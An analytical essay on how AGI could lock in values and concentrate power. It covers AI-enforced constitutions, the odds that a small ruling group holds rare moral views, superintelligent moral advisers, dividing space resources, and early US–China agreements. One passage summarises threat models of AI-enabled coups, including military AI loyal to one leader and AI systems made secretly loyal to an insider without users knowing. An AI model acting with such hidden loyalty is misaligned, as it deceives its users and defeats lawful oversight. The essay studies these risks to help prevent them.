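Hanson's best-known reason for doubting that lock-in could be permanent is that even a ruler of the whole Earth would meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable civilisation. But their definition of lock-in requires only a million years, so Hanson's argument limits how long lock-in could last without showing that it can't happen. Even after meeting aliens, the institution could keep what it already has if territory is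 easy to defend. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will separate all but the nearest galaxies, and an institution that controlled its own group of galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again.

MacAskill's book recommends a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, with rules to stop any one country or ideology from winning in the meantime. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce such rules might lock in the world's values. He expects values to converge much faster under a central regulator than under open competition, and he suspects that many people favour regulation because they want today's values to win.

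The best available answer is that an institution could resist all change except through a few processes it allows, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill accepts in his book that this is a paradox, since society would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that protecting an open process may require some of the same methods as protecting a fixed doctrine. Hanson is therefore right about the danger, because a government that built such a system to protect debate could later use it to end debate. Whether the system protected or ended debate would depend on a few lines in its instructions and on who could change them.

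### What this would mean for rare values

If a moral insight is missing when the founders store their values, the checks against drift could keep it out for good. An AI system whose values changed in response to a good argument for the insight would look just like one that had gone wrong. Copies that hadn't received the argument would detect the conflict with an original rule, and the institution would reset the system. If the Quakers of 1738 could have stored the wealthy elders who opposed Benjamin Lay as permanent judges, those judges might have treated John Woolman's later success against slaveholding as a malfunction.

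The insight could still survive among people without power, since an institution with loyal AI systems would have little reason to censor most ideas. But these people would not affect how the institution used its resources.

A minority would have more influence if the constitution required the institution to respect the population's wishes. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that aims to stay in power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If the people came to want a different system, it would have to give up one of these aims. A minority could then change the system by persuading the public, if the founders had ranked obedience above staying in power.

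The same methods could also protect a minority. Today, a small group's rights and property depend on the goodwill of later majorities and their courts. A constitution enforced by AI could guarantee the group a thousandth of all resources, freedom to live by its values, and the right to argue for them in public. Two countries could make a similar promise in a treaty, as MacAskill suggests, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. Such a guarantee could last far longer than any past charter, and the group could use stored minds of its own to keep its values from fading.

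To get this protection, the group would need some influence when the founders wrote the constitution. Nobody can ask the founders to protect an insight that nobody has had yet, so such an insight can shape the institution only if the rules let later people change its values. But if a later majority can change everything, it can also take away the minority's share. Founders who wanted to protect both existing minorities and future insights would have to make basic rights and the minority's resources unamendable, while letting later people revise the values that guide how everyone else's resources are used.

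## One ruler or a small group: whether rare insights are still represented

If AI systems enforce whatever the founders of an institution write down, a rare value system does best when at least one founder holds it. The chance of that depends on how many founders there are and how they came to power. Concentration of power leaves fewer people in charge, which usually makes it less likely that any of them holds a given minority view. Some people hope this won't matter, because even a lone ruler could use superintelligent AI to work out what he had missed.

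### How AI could concentrate power

Power is unequal today, but many people still have some. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, more than two billion people live in countries with free and fair elections, the largest economy has at most a quarter of the world's income, and the biggest company earns less than 1% of it.

Rulers have also always needed soldiers and officials, whom AI systems could replace. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball points out that rulers also relied on taxes, which people had to be willing to pay, and that data centres could provide this revenue instead. Ball leads an OpenAI team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, but he writes in a personal capacity.

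A coup would be the fastest way to exploit this change. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) summarises an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how AI could make coups easier. A head of state could acquire military AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. An insider could make AI systems secretly loyal to her, and their users might never find out. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

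So far this argument is mostly about what future systems could do. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call a recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot", but that dispute falls far short of a coup. As precautions, a government could buy its military AI from several suppliers, let more than one branch of government oversee it, and require it to obey the law. These rules may be hard to adopt because they would restrain some of the people who would have to adopt them.

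A small group might not need a coup to take power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections, but the candidate who offers voters the nicest material benefits wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people hear and believe. Voters are getting richer and go along with it, so they may never see a reason to resist.

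One country could also outgrow all the others without attacking anybody. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If this continues, AI will eventually do most of the world's research, and a country with most of the AI could get most of the benefit. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its economy every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. It would produce about 90% of world output after five years and 99.6% after ten.

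This example assumes that the others can't catch up, which is disputed. Avi Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, estimated that the United States actually has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argued that it had enough of a lead to slow its AI research. An advantage of that size might last long enough to become decisive. But Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and MacAskill expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. He also thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to slow a very fast one, because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten whoever was in charge.

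Ordinary markets could also concentrate power. If AI can do every job as well and as cheaply as a person, no one's wage can exceed the cost of using AI instead. Most income would then go to the owners of chips, power stations, land and companies, and people who live on wages today would depend on savings, government payments or charity. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* considers whether a handful of companies could take most of this income. One reason to think so is cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders each need a model as good as the other's and so can't settle for a cheaper one. But the economist Jason Furman has called the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive", and companies slightly behind could catch up and drive down prices.

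Even if Furman is right about this, capital income could still replace wages, because competition between AI companies makes AI cheaper and so lowers what human work can earn. But competition would affect how many people hold power afterwards. Far more people would have a say if profits were spread over millions of landowners and shareholders than if they went to the owners of two or three companies.

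### The chance that somebody in power holds the view

Suppose that one person in 1,000 holds a certain moral view, and that n people share all the power after AGI. If these people are a random sample of humanity, the chance that none of them holds the view is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table also shows the result for a view held by one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

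| Number of people in power | View held by 1 in 1,000 | View held by 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

These figures are worse if a good future needs several different insights. Suppose it needs five, and one person in 1,000 holds any given one, independently of the others. A random group of 10,000 would almost certainly include somebody with each insight. A random group of 1,000 would have a 10% chance of including all five, and a group of ten would have about one chance in ten billion.

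Concentration does not change the average share of resources that a rare view can expect. If one person in 1,000 holds the view, a random dictator has a one in 1,000 chance of holding it and giving it everything. Among a million random people with equal power, about 1,000 hold it and control about a thousandth of the resources, so the average is the same. The view still loses from concentration, because with many people in power it would almost certainly have someone who could argue for it among equals or use their share to trade for what it values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view, so trade is less likely to lead to a mostly-great future.

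### Why rulers are not a random sample

People who come to power together tend to think alike, since they may belong to the same party, company or family and may have chosen each other because they agree. Suppose 1,000 people in power belong to ten factions of 100, and everyone in a faction has the same moral views. Their views then vary only as much as those of ten independent people, so the chance that at least one of them holds the one-in-1,000 view falls from 63% to 1%.

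Selection can also help a rare view. The people who run AI companies might gain power, and they may have thought about digital minds much more than most people have. If one in 50 of them held a view held by only one in 1,000 people generally, a group of ten of them would have an 18% chance of including someone who held it. But views found mainly among poor people, or in countries without advanced AI, would probably be less likely to be represented than in a random sample.

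Personality may also matter. MacAskill thinks that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely to have the "dark tetrad" traits of sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy. He believes they would be more likely than an average person with the same power to do something extremely bad, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment. He cites a Scientific American blog post and an Italian magazine article, both on the psychology of dictators, which are thin evidence for a claim about a whole class of people.

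Past dictators may also be a poor guide to the values of someone who took power with AI. They had to win by intrigue and violence, whereas this person might need less of either and more technical understanding and foresight. It is unclear how good an average person's values are, so a dictator's values could be far from ideal without being worse than average.

MacAskill would like the people who make the key decisions to be humble, thoughtful and morally serious, among other things. A person who tries to take sole control probably lacks some of these traits, even if he is neither a sadist nor a psychopath, since he must be willing to overrule everybody else. That attitude makes him less likely to adopt an insight he doesn't already have.

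### What a ruler could learn from superintelligent advisers

When Moorhouse and MacAskill showed people drafts of their essay, a surprising number thought that even a global dictator might well bring about a mostly-great future. They reasoned that the dictator would find out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in achieving it.

This could happen under what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. With only one ruler, agreement among the powerful is automatic, but he still needs both an accurate view and the motivation to act on it.

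Advanced AI could reason about ethics better than any human, so it could greatly help a ruler reflect on his values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy at all. A ruler could also run billions of simulations of himself, each reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point. Some moral disagreements are about facts. For example, two people who disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia may disagree only about what would happen afterwards, and better forecasts could settle the matter.

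But the ruler has to want to know the answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting a particular thing that one believes to be good from wanting whatever is good. Alice might work to help the poor and believe this is the best thing she can do, but carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Most people seem to be more like Alice than someone searching for the truth about ethics. They want more of the things they like, including their own power. A ruler like this would ask his advisers how to get what he already wants. He might also let them reflect only within limits, for example by assuming that his religion is true or that only biological humans matter.

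Even people who take ethics seriously may not want to act on whatever conclusions they would reach through reflection. For example, you might well buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests before a stranger's.

The advisers could try to explain their reasoning, but an argument that would convince somebody after a million years of reflection may not convince the ruler in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

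A lot would depend on who designed the advisers. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says he would like AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and motivated to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it is easier to give them a good enough method of moral reasoning than a good enough set of values. An AI system may correct a slightly wrong method, but it is more likely to preserve slightly wrong values. He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want predictable models that avoid controversy, and because a system with its own idea of the good may be harder to control. A dictator would have the same reasons to avoid them and could use loyal AI systems to keep his original values in force.

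### If there are moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because people's beliefs may then move towards the same truth. But that truth may be unwelcome. Whether a ruler would act on it depends partly on how moral belief relates to motivation, which philosophers disagree about.

Internalists hold that nobody can really believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat averse to it. If they are right, a ruler who learned the moral truth would feel some pull to act on it. That gives him a reason not to find out, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists hold that a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and be no less willing to do it. If they are right, a ruler could ask his advisers for the moral truth, accept their answer, and do nothing about it, just as plenty of people believe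 they ought to give more to charity and still don't.

### If there are no moral facts

If there are no moral facts, the simplest view is that one outcome is better than another from your perspective if you prefer it. Other people would then converge on the "correct" view only if they came to share your present preferences. This is very unlikely, partly because many of your preferences are about you. For example, you care much more about not starving than about people in general not starving.

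Convergence is more likely if the better outcome is whichever one you would prefer after ideal reflection. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that facts and logic would still leave many moral questions open. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anything matters besides welfare, how to trade off different goods, or how quickly each additional unit of the same good declines in value.

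They would also have to decide how to reflect. Some people would give more weight to their intuitions and others to simple theories. People might also differ in how they resolve conflicts between their own preferences and in how far they would let themselves move from their present views. An objectively correct way of reflecting would settle these choices, but someone who doubts that objective moral truths exist has little reason to believe in an objectively correct way of finding them.

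People's agreement today is weak evidence that they would agree after reflection. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once people have enough of them, they will turn to what they want for its own sake. Hedonists, who think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, may then want a life close to undifferentiated bliss. Others may want a life that satisfies as many preferences as possible, and somebody in permanent bliss might have few preferences to satisfy. People today also have practical reasons to conform, since they can lose friends and business over unusual moral views.

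In the notes to their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which everyone starts from the same point and wanders in random directions. The expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The model illustrates why people who have reflected very little may have similar views now and very different ones later. But it assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards one place, which believers in convergence dispute.

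The notes also mention a study by Jackson and Medvedev (2024), which found that moral views in Western countries and the rest of the world have diverged over the last 40 years on issues such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia. Acceptance rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. Moorhouse and MacAskill have not vetted the study, and they note that the result depends on which values the researchers chose to measure.

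### The best case for convergence

Convergence is most plausible if people can recognise value directly in experience. It is hard to imagine being in intense pain without knowing it. If the goodness of an experience is equally obvious to whoever has it, humans, aliens and AI systems could all discover it in the same way. Even a selfish ruler might learn what is valuable by pursuing his own happiness.

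Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has some merit but are not confident in it. The best experiences may also be so alien that the ruler could not have them, just as a bat can't learn what human life is like without ceasing to be a bat. He would have to create other beings to have these experiences, and if he were purely self-interested, he would have no reason to do that.

Someone who doubts that moral facts exist could still point out that every mind finds some experiences attractive and others aversive, which might give everyone similar goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people often value experiences they find unpleasant, such as intense exercise or leaving their comfort zone.

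Other readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that they expected to care, after reflection, about other people getting what they want. A ruler who cared about this could help rare value systems a great deal by giving resources to their holders, even without sharing their views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that reflection may change people so much that this concern would not last. They compare the expectation to a six-year-old's belief that she and her classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison shows that such concern could fade, but gives little reason to think it usually would.

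Convergence might also come from selection. People who care about the distant future are likely to save more, so they could eventually own most of the world's wealth. But some patient people have selfish or mistaken goals, and the most important decisions may come too early for this process to matter. Selection also requires many owners who can save at different rates, so it can't happen if one person already owns everything.

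The case against convergence has two weak points. If there are no moral facts, the case depends heavily on the claim that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great. If many kinds of society and experience are nearly as good as the best, people who roughly agree will lose little by disagreeing about details. If there are moral facts, the prediction that people would ignore them is based largely on how people behave today. Nobody knows how people would respond to an adviser who understood them better than their closest friends and had years to talk to them.

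A ruler can also adopt a single insight with much less than full convergence. Suppose he already hates suffering but wrongly believes that digital minds cannot suffer. If his advisers can show him that they can, he may change his policy without changing his basic values. Advisers are less likely to succeed if accepting the insight would mean caring about something new, and perhaps least likely if it would mean sharing his power.

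### Should the champion of a rare view seek power?

If other people will not come to share an insight, the person who holds it might conclude that she should get as much power as she can. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this argument and mostly reject it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a world with almost no convergence between people who start from different preferences with one in which a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge. They find it less plausible that humans would converge with each other but not with other minds, a middle view that many people hold, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to the same narrow target. If humans converged because of something about the world itself, such as much better arguments for one view, other minds would probably converge on the same view.

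Suppose first that there is almost no convergence, and that the champion starts with a billionth of all power. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if she had all the power. That is ten times her share, because she might influence some major decisions or trade with others. If she spends her life gaining power and ends up with a hundred times as much, and value rises in proportion, the gain is

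100 × 10⁻⁸ − 10⁻⁸ = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one part in a million.

Now suppose there is broad convergence. Civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it does, the future is on average worth 10% of the best possible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. To match the gain from seeking power, she would have to raise the chance of survival by about 0.001 percentage points, or raise the 10% figure by about 0.00012 percentage points. MacAskill thinks a person who devotes her life to either task can do better than that.

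The essay's thresholds are slightly different, at one part in 100,000 for survival and one part in a million for the value of a surviving future. They are about right if they are amounts added to the 80% and the 10%. If they are proportional improvements, both should be about one part in 80,000, and the second is about twelve times too low. This makes little difference to the conclusion if MacAskill is right about how much one person can achieve, but he bases that claim on personal judgement and gives no data.

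The result also depends on how likely each world is. If the champion puts 90% on almost no convergence and 10% on broad convergence, work on shared conditions has to achieve nine times as much to break even. She would then have to raise the 10% figure by about 0.0011 percentage points, which is still very little.

Her starting power matters far more. The table below keeps the other assumptions the same, including that value is ten times her share of power.

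| Share of power at the start | Gain from a hundredfold increase, as a share of the best possible value | Equally good rise in the value of a surviving future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.00012 percentage points |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.12 percentage points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 12 percentage points |

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. So it gives almost everyone a reason not to seek power, but not the few who might be able to take over. The head of a leading AI company who was convinced of a rare insight would need some other reason to hold back, such as the harm that taking over would do or the chance that the insight is wrong. The calculation includes neither, and it treats the hundredfold gain in power as certain.

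MacAskill also gives a more personal reason for acting as if there is broad convergence. If there is none, he expects that after reflection he would care much less about what happens on a cosmic scale and hold values closer to common sense. He calls this reason much more debatable, and it does not apply to people whose values would not change in this way.

Someone who champions an important insight should be more optimistic about convergence than other people are. If many people would accept her view after reflection, she can gain more by keeping powerful people free to reflect than by trying to outdo them. If she thinks almost nobody would ever accept it, she should ask why she is so confident in it.

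### Open debate or a wise ruler

MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people feel pressure to justify their views to those who disagree. John Woolman could visit Quaker slaveholders at home and reason with them, but a dictator can avoid critics altogether. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect extensively or later give up power, but thinks this is less likely than if power were shared.

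A critic could reply that debate may stop working even if many people keep their power. If AI systems become much more persuasive than people, the side with the most persuasive system may win even if that side is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves worry that some ideas could be so catchy that nearly everyone who considered them would adopt them and never give them up. They also worry that competition could determine the future without anybody choosing it. A wise ruler might prevent both problems by limiting AI persuasion, paying people to argue against him, and delaying irreversible decisions until he had heard the best case for many different views.

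*For A Deep Reflection* argues that humanity should deliberately organise reflection before it transforms the universe, rather than leave this to the unplanned decisions of private actors. It argues that the delay would be short because AI could do much of the thinking. But this doesn't require a single ruler, since many governments could agree to it.

A ruler's moral development might also take longer than the amount of AI labour suggests. The ruler could receive a perfect summary of every moral argument and still need decades to come to care about the conclusions. In November 2026, Stefan Torges of Forethought wrote that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates a similar problem by comparing technology that advances ten times as fast, while people stay the same, to living through the last century's changes awake for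 only an hour and forty minutes a day.

History gives some support to MacAskill's side. Quaker abolitionists succeeded partly because no single authority could silence every critic of slavery. But no past ruler had superintelligent advisers, so history provides little evidence about what a wise ruler could do with them.

A stronger argument for keeping power dispersed is that it leaves room for mistakes. Suppose any given ruler has a 10% chance of reflecting well. If there is only one ruler, nobody can correct him if he fails. With twenty independent rulers, there is an 88% chance that at least one reflects well. That ruler would still have to persuade or trade with the others, and if all twenty relied on the same AI adviser, they might all make the same mistake.

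## Dividing resources before values are settled: space claims and early agreements

Keeping power dispersed helps a rare value system only if its holders still own something when the distribution of resources stops changing. Almost all the resources people could ever own are in space, and nobody owns them yet. If an intelligence explosion makes other stars reachable, countries and companies might claim most of them within a few decades, while people still disagree deeply about what to do with them.

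### Why the first division could last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, written for Forethought, MacAskill argues that whoever first settles a star system may be able to keep it indefinitely. He also points out that the solar system contains a negligible share of the universe's matter and energy, since the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and there are billions of other galaxies.

Reaching the rest may also take relatively little energy. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. A rough calculation for the Milky Way supports his estimate. The Sun gives off about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules in an hour. Divided among 100 billion stars, with none wasted, that energy could accelerate about 25 kilograms per star to 99% of the speed of light.

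The energy figures come from physics, but nobody knows how to collect so much of the Sun's output or how to slow such a craft down when it arrives. MacAskill imagines the craft carrying an AGI and microscopic robots that build an industry from local materials, and nobody knows whether that is possible either.

The argument also depends on defence-dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. If star systems are easy enough to defend, even a weak owner can keep one, and shares change only through gifts and trade. Castles and trenches once gave defenders a similar advantage on Earth, until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that the advantage could last if it still held once people had invented everything possible.

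The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses physics to argue for this in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He imagines a war between two galaxies whose civilisations are equally advanced and can use all the energy around them, and concludes that the attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than the defender. Distance is a major reason, since a laser beam that takes millions of years to arrive can easily miss anything that has moved. Millidge assumes that nobody can travel faster than light, and says his conclusions may not hold if they can.

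His conclusion applies to equals, and a newly landed probe is not the equal of an established civilisation nearby. Neighbouring stars are also hundreds of thousands of times closer together than neighbouring large galaxies. His argument is therefore weakest for the earliest claims, which settlers would make within our own galaxy.

It also does not cover the struggle to get off Earth. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States might then be able to lock its rivals out of space, though they could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to develop this power but hold back from using it. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*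 guesses that very fast growth on Earth could give one country a decisive advantage before space matters.

### What a minority would get under four rules

A value system held by 0.1% of humanity has about eight million adherents. They own 0.1% of the world's wealth if they are as rich as the average person, and 0.01% if they have a tenth as much. The table compares what each group could expect under four ways of dividing the stars.

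| Rule | Group with average wealth | Group with a tenth of average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Nothing, unless members control or part-own the spacecraft | Almost certainly nothing |
| Auction | 0.1%, or about 1% if it bids much harder than others | 0.01%, or about 0.1% if it bids much harder |
| Equal shares per person | 0.1% | 0.1%, if members don't sell early |
| Allocation by a world body | Anything from nothing to more than 0.1% | The same, but with less money for lobbying |

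An auction favors people who care a lot about distant resources. If a group with about 0.1% of all wealth spends half of it on stars while everyone else spends a twentieth of theirs, the group gets about 1% of the stars. This helps people with linear preferences, who value each additional star as much as the last, whether or not those preferences are moral.

Equal shares protect the poorer group best, but someone has to decide who counts as a person. If digital minds get shares too, whoever copies them fastest could end up with nearly everything. If digital minds have moral status but get no shares, most of those affected may own nothing.

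A world body's decision would depend on its voting rules. In the United Nations General Assembly, for example, eight million people living in one country could have a seat of their own, with one vote in 193, while the same number scattered across every country would have none. The body could also favour moral diversity and give small groups more than their numbers warrant, but only if a majority agreed.

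A first-come rule is the worst of the four for nearly all minorities, though it could hugely benefit a rare view whose few holders happened to run a launch company. It may also be what happens if nobody chooses a rule. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought) describes current US policy as very permissive towards private companies that extract resources in space.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that a first-come rule could work well if owners can trade. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, hoarding a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized property rights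 to common ownership, which weakens the incentive to put resources to use, and to millions of tiny holdings, which would force anyone with a large project to bargain with every owner.

This may be right about efficiency, but it does little for a minority that starts with nothing, because trade moves a star to the highest bidder and the first owner keeps the money. Oil had substitutes, but matter and energy in general may not. The US government could also break up Standard Oil because the company could not resist by force, while the owner of an easily defended star system might refuse.

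### Can patient savers catch up?

A minority that starts with a small share might increase it by saving, if its members care more about the distant future than other people do. For example, if wealth earns 5% a year and most people spend two fifths of their earnings while the minority spends nothing, the minority's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster.

Suppose the minority starts with 0.1% of all wealth, or 1 unit for every 999 that others have. Over t years, its wealth relative to everyone else's grows by a factor of e^(0.02t). The minority owns half of everything when this factor reaches 999, after about 345 years. If an auction fixes everyone's shares after 20 years, the minority has only about 0.15%. To reach half by then, its wealth would have to grow about 35 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's.

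Very fast economic growth could produce a gap nearly that large. If wealth earned 70% a year and other people still spent two fifths of the return, the minority would own about 21% after 20 years. But even after this spending, other people's wealth would still grow by about half every year, and they might run out of things to buy.

Longer lives could also shrink the gap. Goldstein and Salib note that someone who expects to live for thousands of years has selfish reasons to care about the distant future. If most people become patient, patience is no longer an advantage. Patient people might win a very long contest, but there is little reason to expect them to win one that ends within decades. Even if they did win, their values could still be selfish or mistaken.

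### Whether competition would go on after the division

Researchers disagree about whether competition will keep changing how resources are divided among value systems. MacAskill thinks these changes could stop, because no group can conquer another in a defence-dominant world and there may be no new inventions left to shift the balance of power. A group that wants to keep its values could also copy the methods of more successful groups and later use the resources it gains for its own goals.

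The main counterargument is that keeping values unchanged can slow a group's expansion. If one group spends years testing whether its settlers will stay loyal to its values, while another sends settlers immediately and doesn't mind if their values change, the second group will reach more star systems first. Its descendants will have a mixture of values, and those that expand fastest will again claim the most territory. Competition could therefore continue to select among values even if every group planned ahead perfectly.

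This argument is strongest while some space remains unclaimed. Once every reachable star system has an owner who can defend it, expanding faster no longer helps. However, settling distant galaxies could take billions of years, and rivalry could continue inside each owner's territory.

Continued competition would help rare insights only if it rewarded being right. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might, because someone who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome moral arguments may die there without followers, while someone who preaches to others risks hearing their arguments in return. If open discussion favours the truth, they say, moral progress should follow. But this assumes that isolation is a disadvantage, and a ruler who can live forever in a star system that nobody can conquer loses very little by refusing to listen.

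### Agreeing on shares before anyone has won

If two rivals expect one of them to end up with nearly everything, both may prefer to agree on a split while they are still unsure which of them it will be. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to insurance, which you can buy only before your house burns down.

In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser is left with 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In mathematical terms, the value of r units is log₁₀(r). Racing is then worth

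0.5 × log₁₀(10,000) + 0.5 × log₁₀(1) = 2,

which is also the value of a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 units each would be far better for both.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

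The table also suggests why the two countries should agree early. On average, waiting always reduces the amount left to bargain over. If both have already taken everything they know into account, neither can predict which way the odds will move. But suppose news next year will change even odds to 90–10 in favour of one of them. Whichever country it favours, the amount left to bargain over will fall from 9,800 units to about 6,020.

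These results depend heavily on the assumption that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If both countries valued every unit equally, an even chance of 10,000 units would be worth about as much as 5,000 for certain, and they would gain nothing by splitting the total. The example therefore fits governments that mainly want security and prosperity, but it fits poorly if either government's leaders want as much of the universe as possible to serve some ideal.

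A deal like this also does little by itself to protect rare values, because it leaves two governments in charge instead of one. If each government had a single ruler chosen at random, the chance that at least one ruler held a view shared by one person in 1,000 would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.2%. Most of the benefit to rare values would have to come from inside the two countries, for example if one let its citizens own resources and argue about how to use them.

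The deal would also be hard to enforce, because whichever country pulls ahead could break its promise, and sanctions won't deter a government that is about to control everything. The paper suggests that the two countries could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the deal, or rely on AI systems to enforce the treaty. It acknowledges that one side might build the crucial technology in secret, but leans toward the view that some combination of methods would work.

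Real negotiations are far from such an agreement. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't promise either a share of future resources or let them inspect each other's AI systems. At most, regular talks could make it easier to raise these subjects later. Parrack and Davidson argue that America's lead in rocket launches could influence a larger bargain even if there is never a space race. If so, the two countries' odds may already be fairly uneven, and China would have less to bargain with.

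### Betting on a moral view

Individuals could also make early deals, some of which would suit holders of rare views better than a treaty between governments. Forethought gives the example of Ava, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true. If it is, she believes resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Without a deal, each will have 50 units whether or not the theory is true. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory turns out to be true, and Ava agrees to give Ben 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holdings rise slightly, from 50 units to 50.4. The expected value of Ava's holdings, by her own moral standards, rises from 545 to about 1,040.

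If Ava can trade only with Ben, she can at most double her resources if the theory is true. In a large market at the same odds, she could stake everything and end up with ten times as much. Likewise, a minority with 0.1% of all resources could end up with 1% if its view proved correct, and nothing otherwise.

Somebody would have to decide which side had won the bet. Both sides could agree in advance on the exact question and on a future AI model they trusted to answer it, and cancel the bet if the model reached no conclusion. This would be difficult when one side held a view that most people found strange, because most people might not trust a model that endorsed it.

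Holders of a rare view would also win the bet when they may need the winnings least, because many people might adopt the view anyway if a widely trusted AI adviser declared it correct. The winnings would matter more if people accepted the verdict but didn't act on it. If the adviser wrongly rejected the view, its holders would lose their resources because of the adviser's mistake.

Whether courts would enforce such bets depends on how people come to own space resources. In an auction, both sides could deposit their stakes with a third party beforehand, and the winner could bid with the total. People treated the first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies as a joke, but such auctions have since raised tens of billions of dollars in the United States, so auctioning space is less far-fetched than it sounds. If a government instead gave every citizen a share, most people's wealth would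 arrive after the bet, so they would have to stake future income. Courts in most common-law countries won't let people sign away income that isn't yet under contract. If nobody could sell their share, people could trade only political influence, for example by swapping votes.

### Why early deals could be premature

People who make these deals may not understand what they are giving up. Regretting a deal because the reasoning behind it was bad is more serious than regretting a bet because it lost. Someone might sell a claim to a million stars because she can't imagine what she would do with them, and later think of a moral purpose that requires them all. If AI does all the work by then, she can't earn the money to buy them back.

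Russia's experience in the 1990s shows that even an equal division may not last. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about shares, and sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A poor minority that received equal shares in the stars might lose them the same way.

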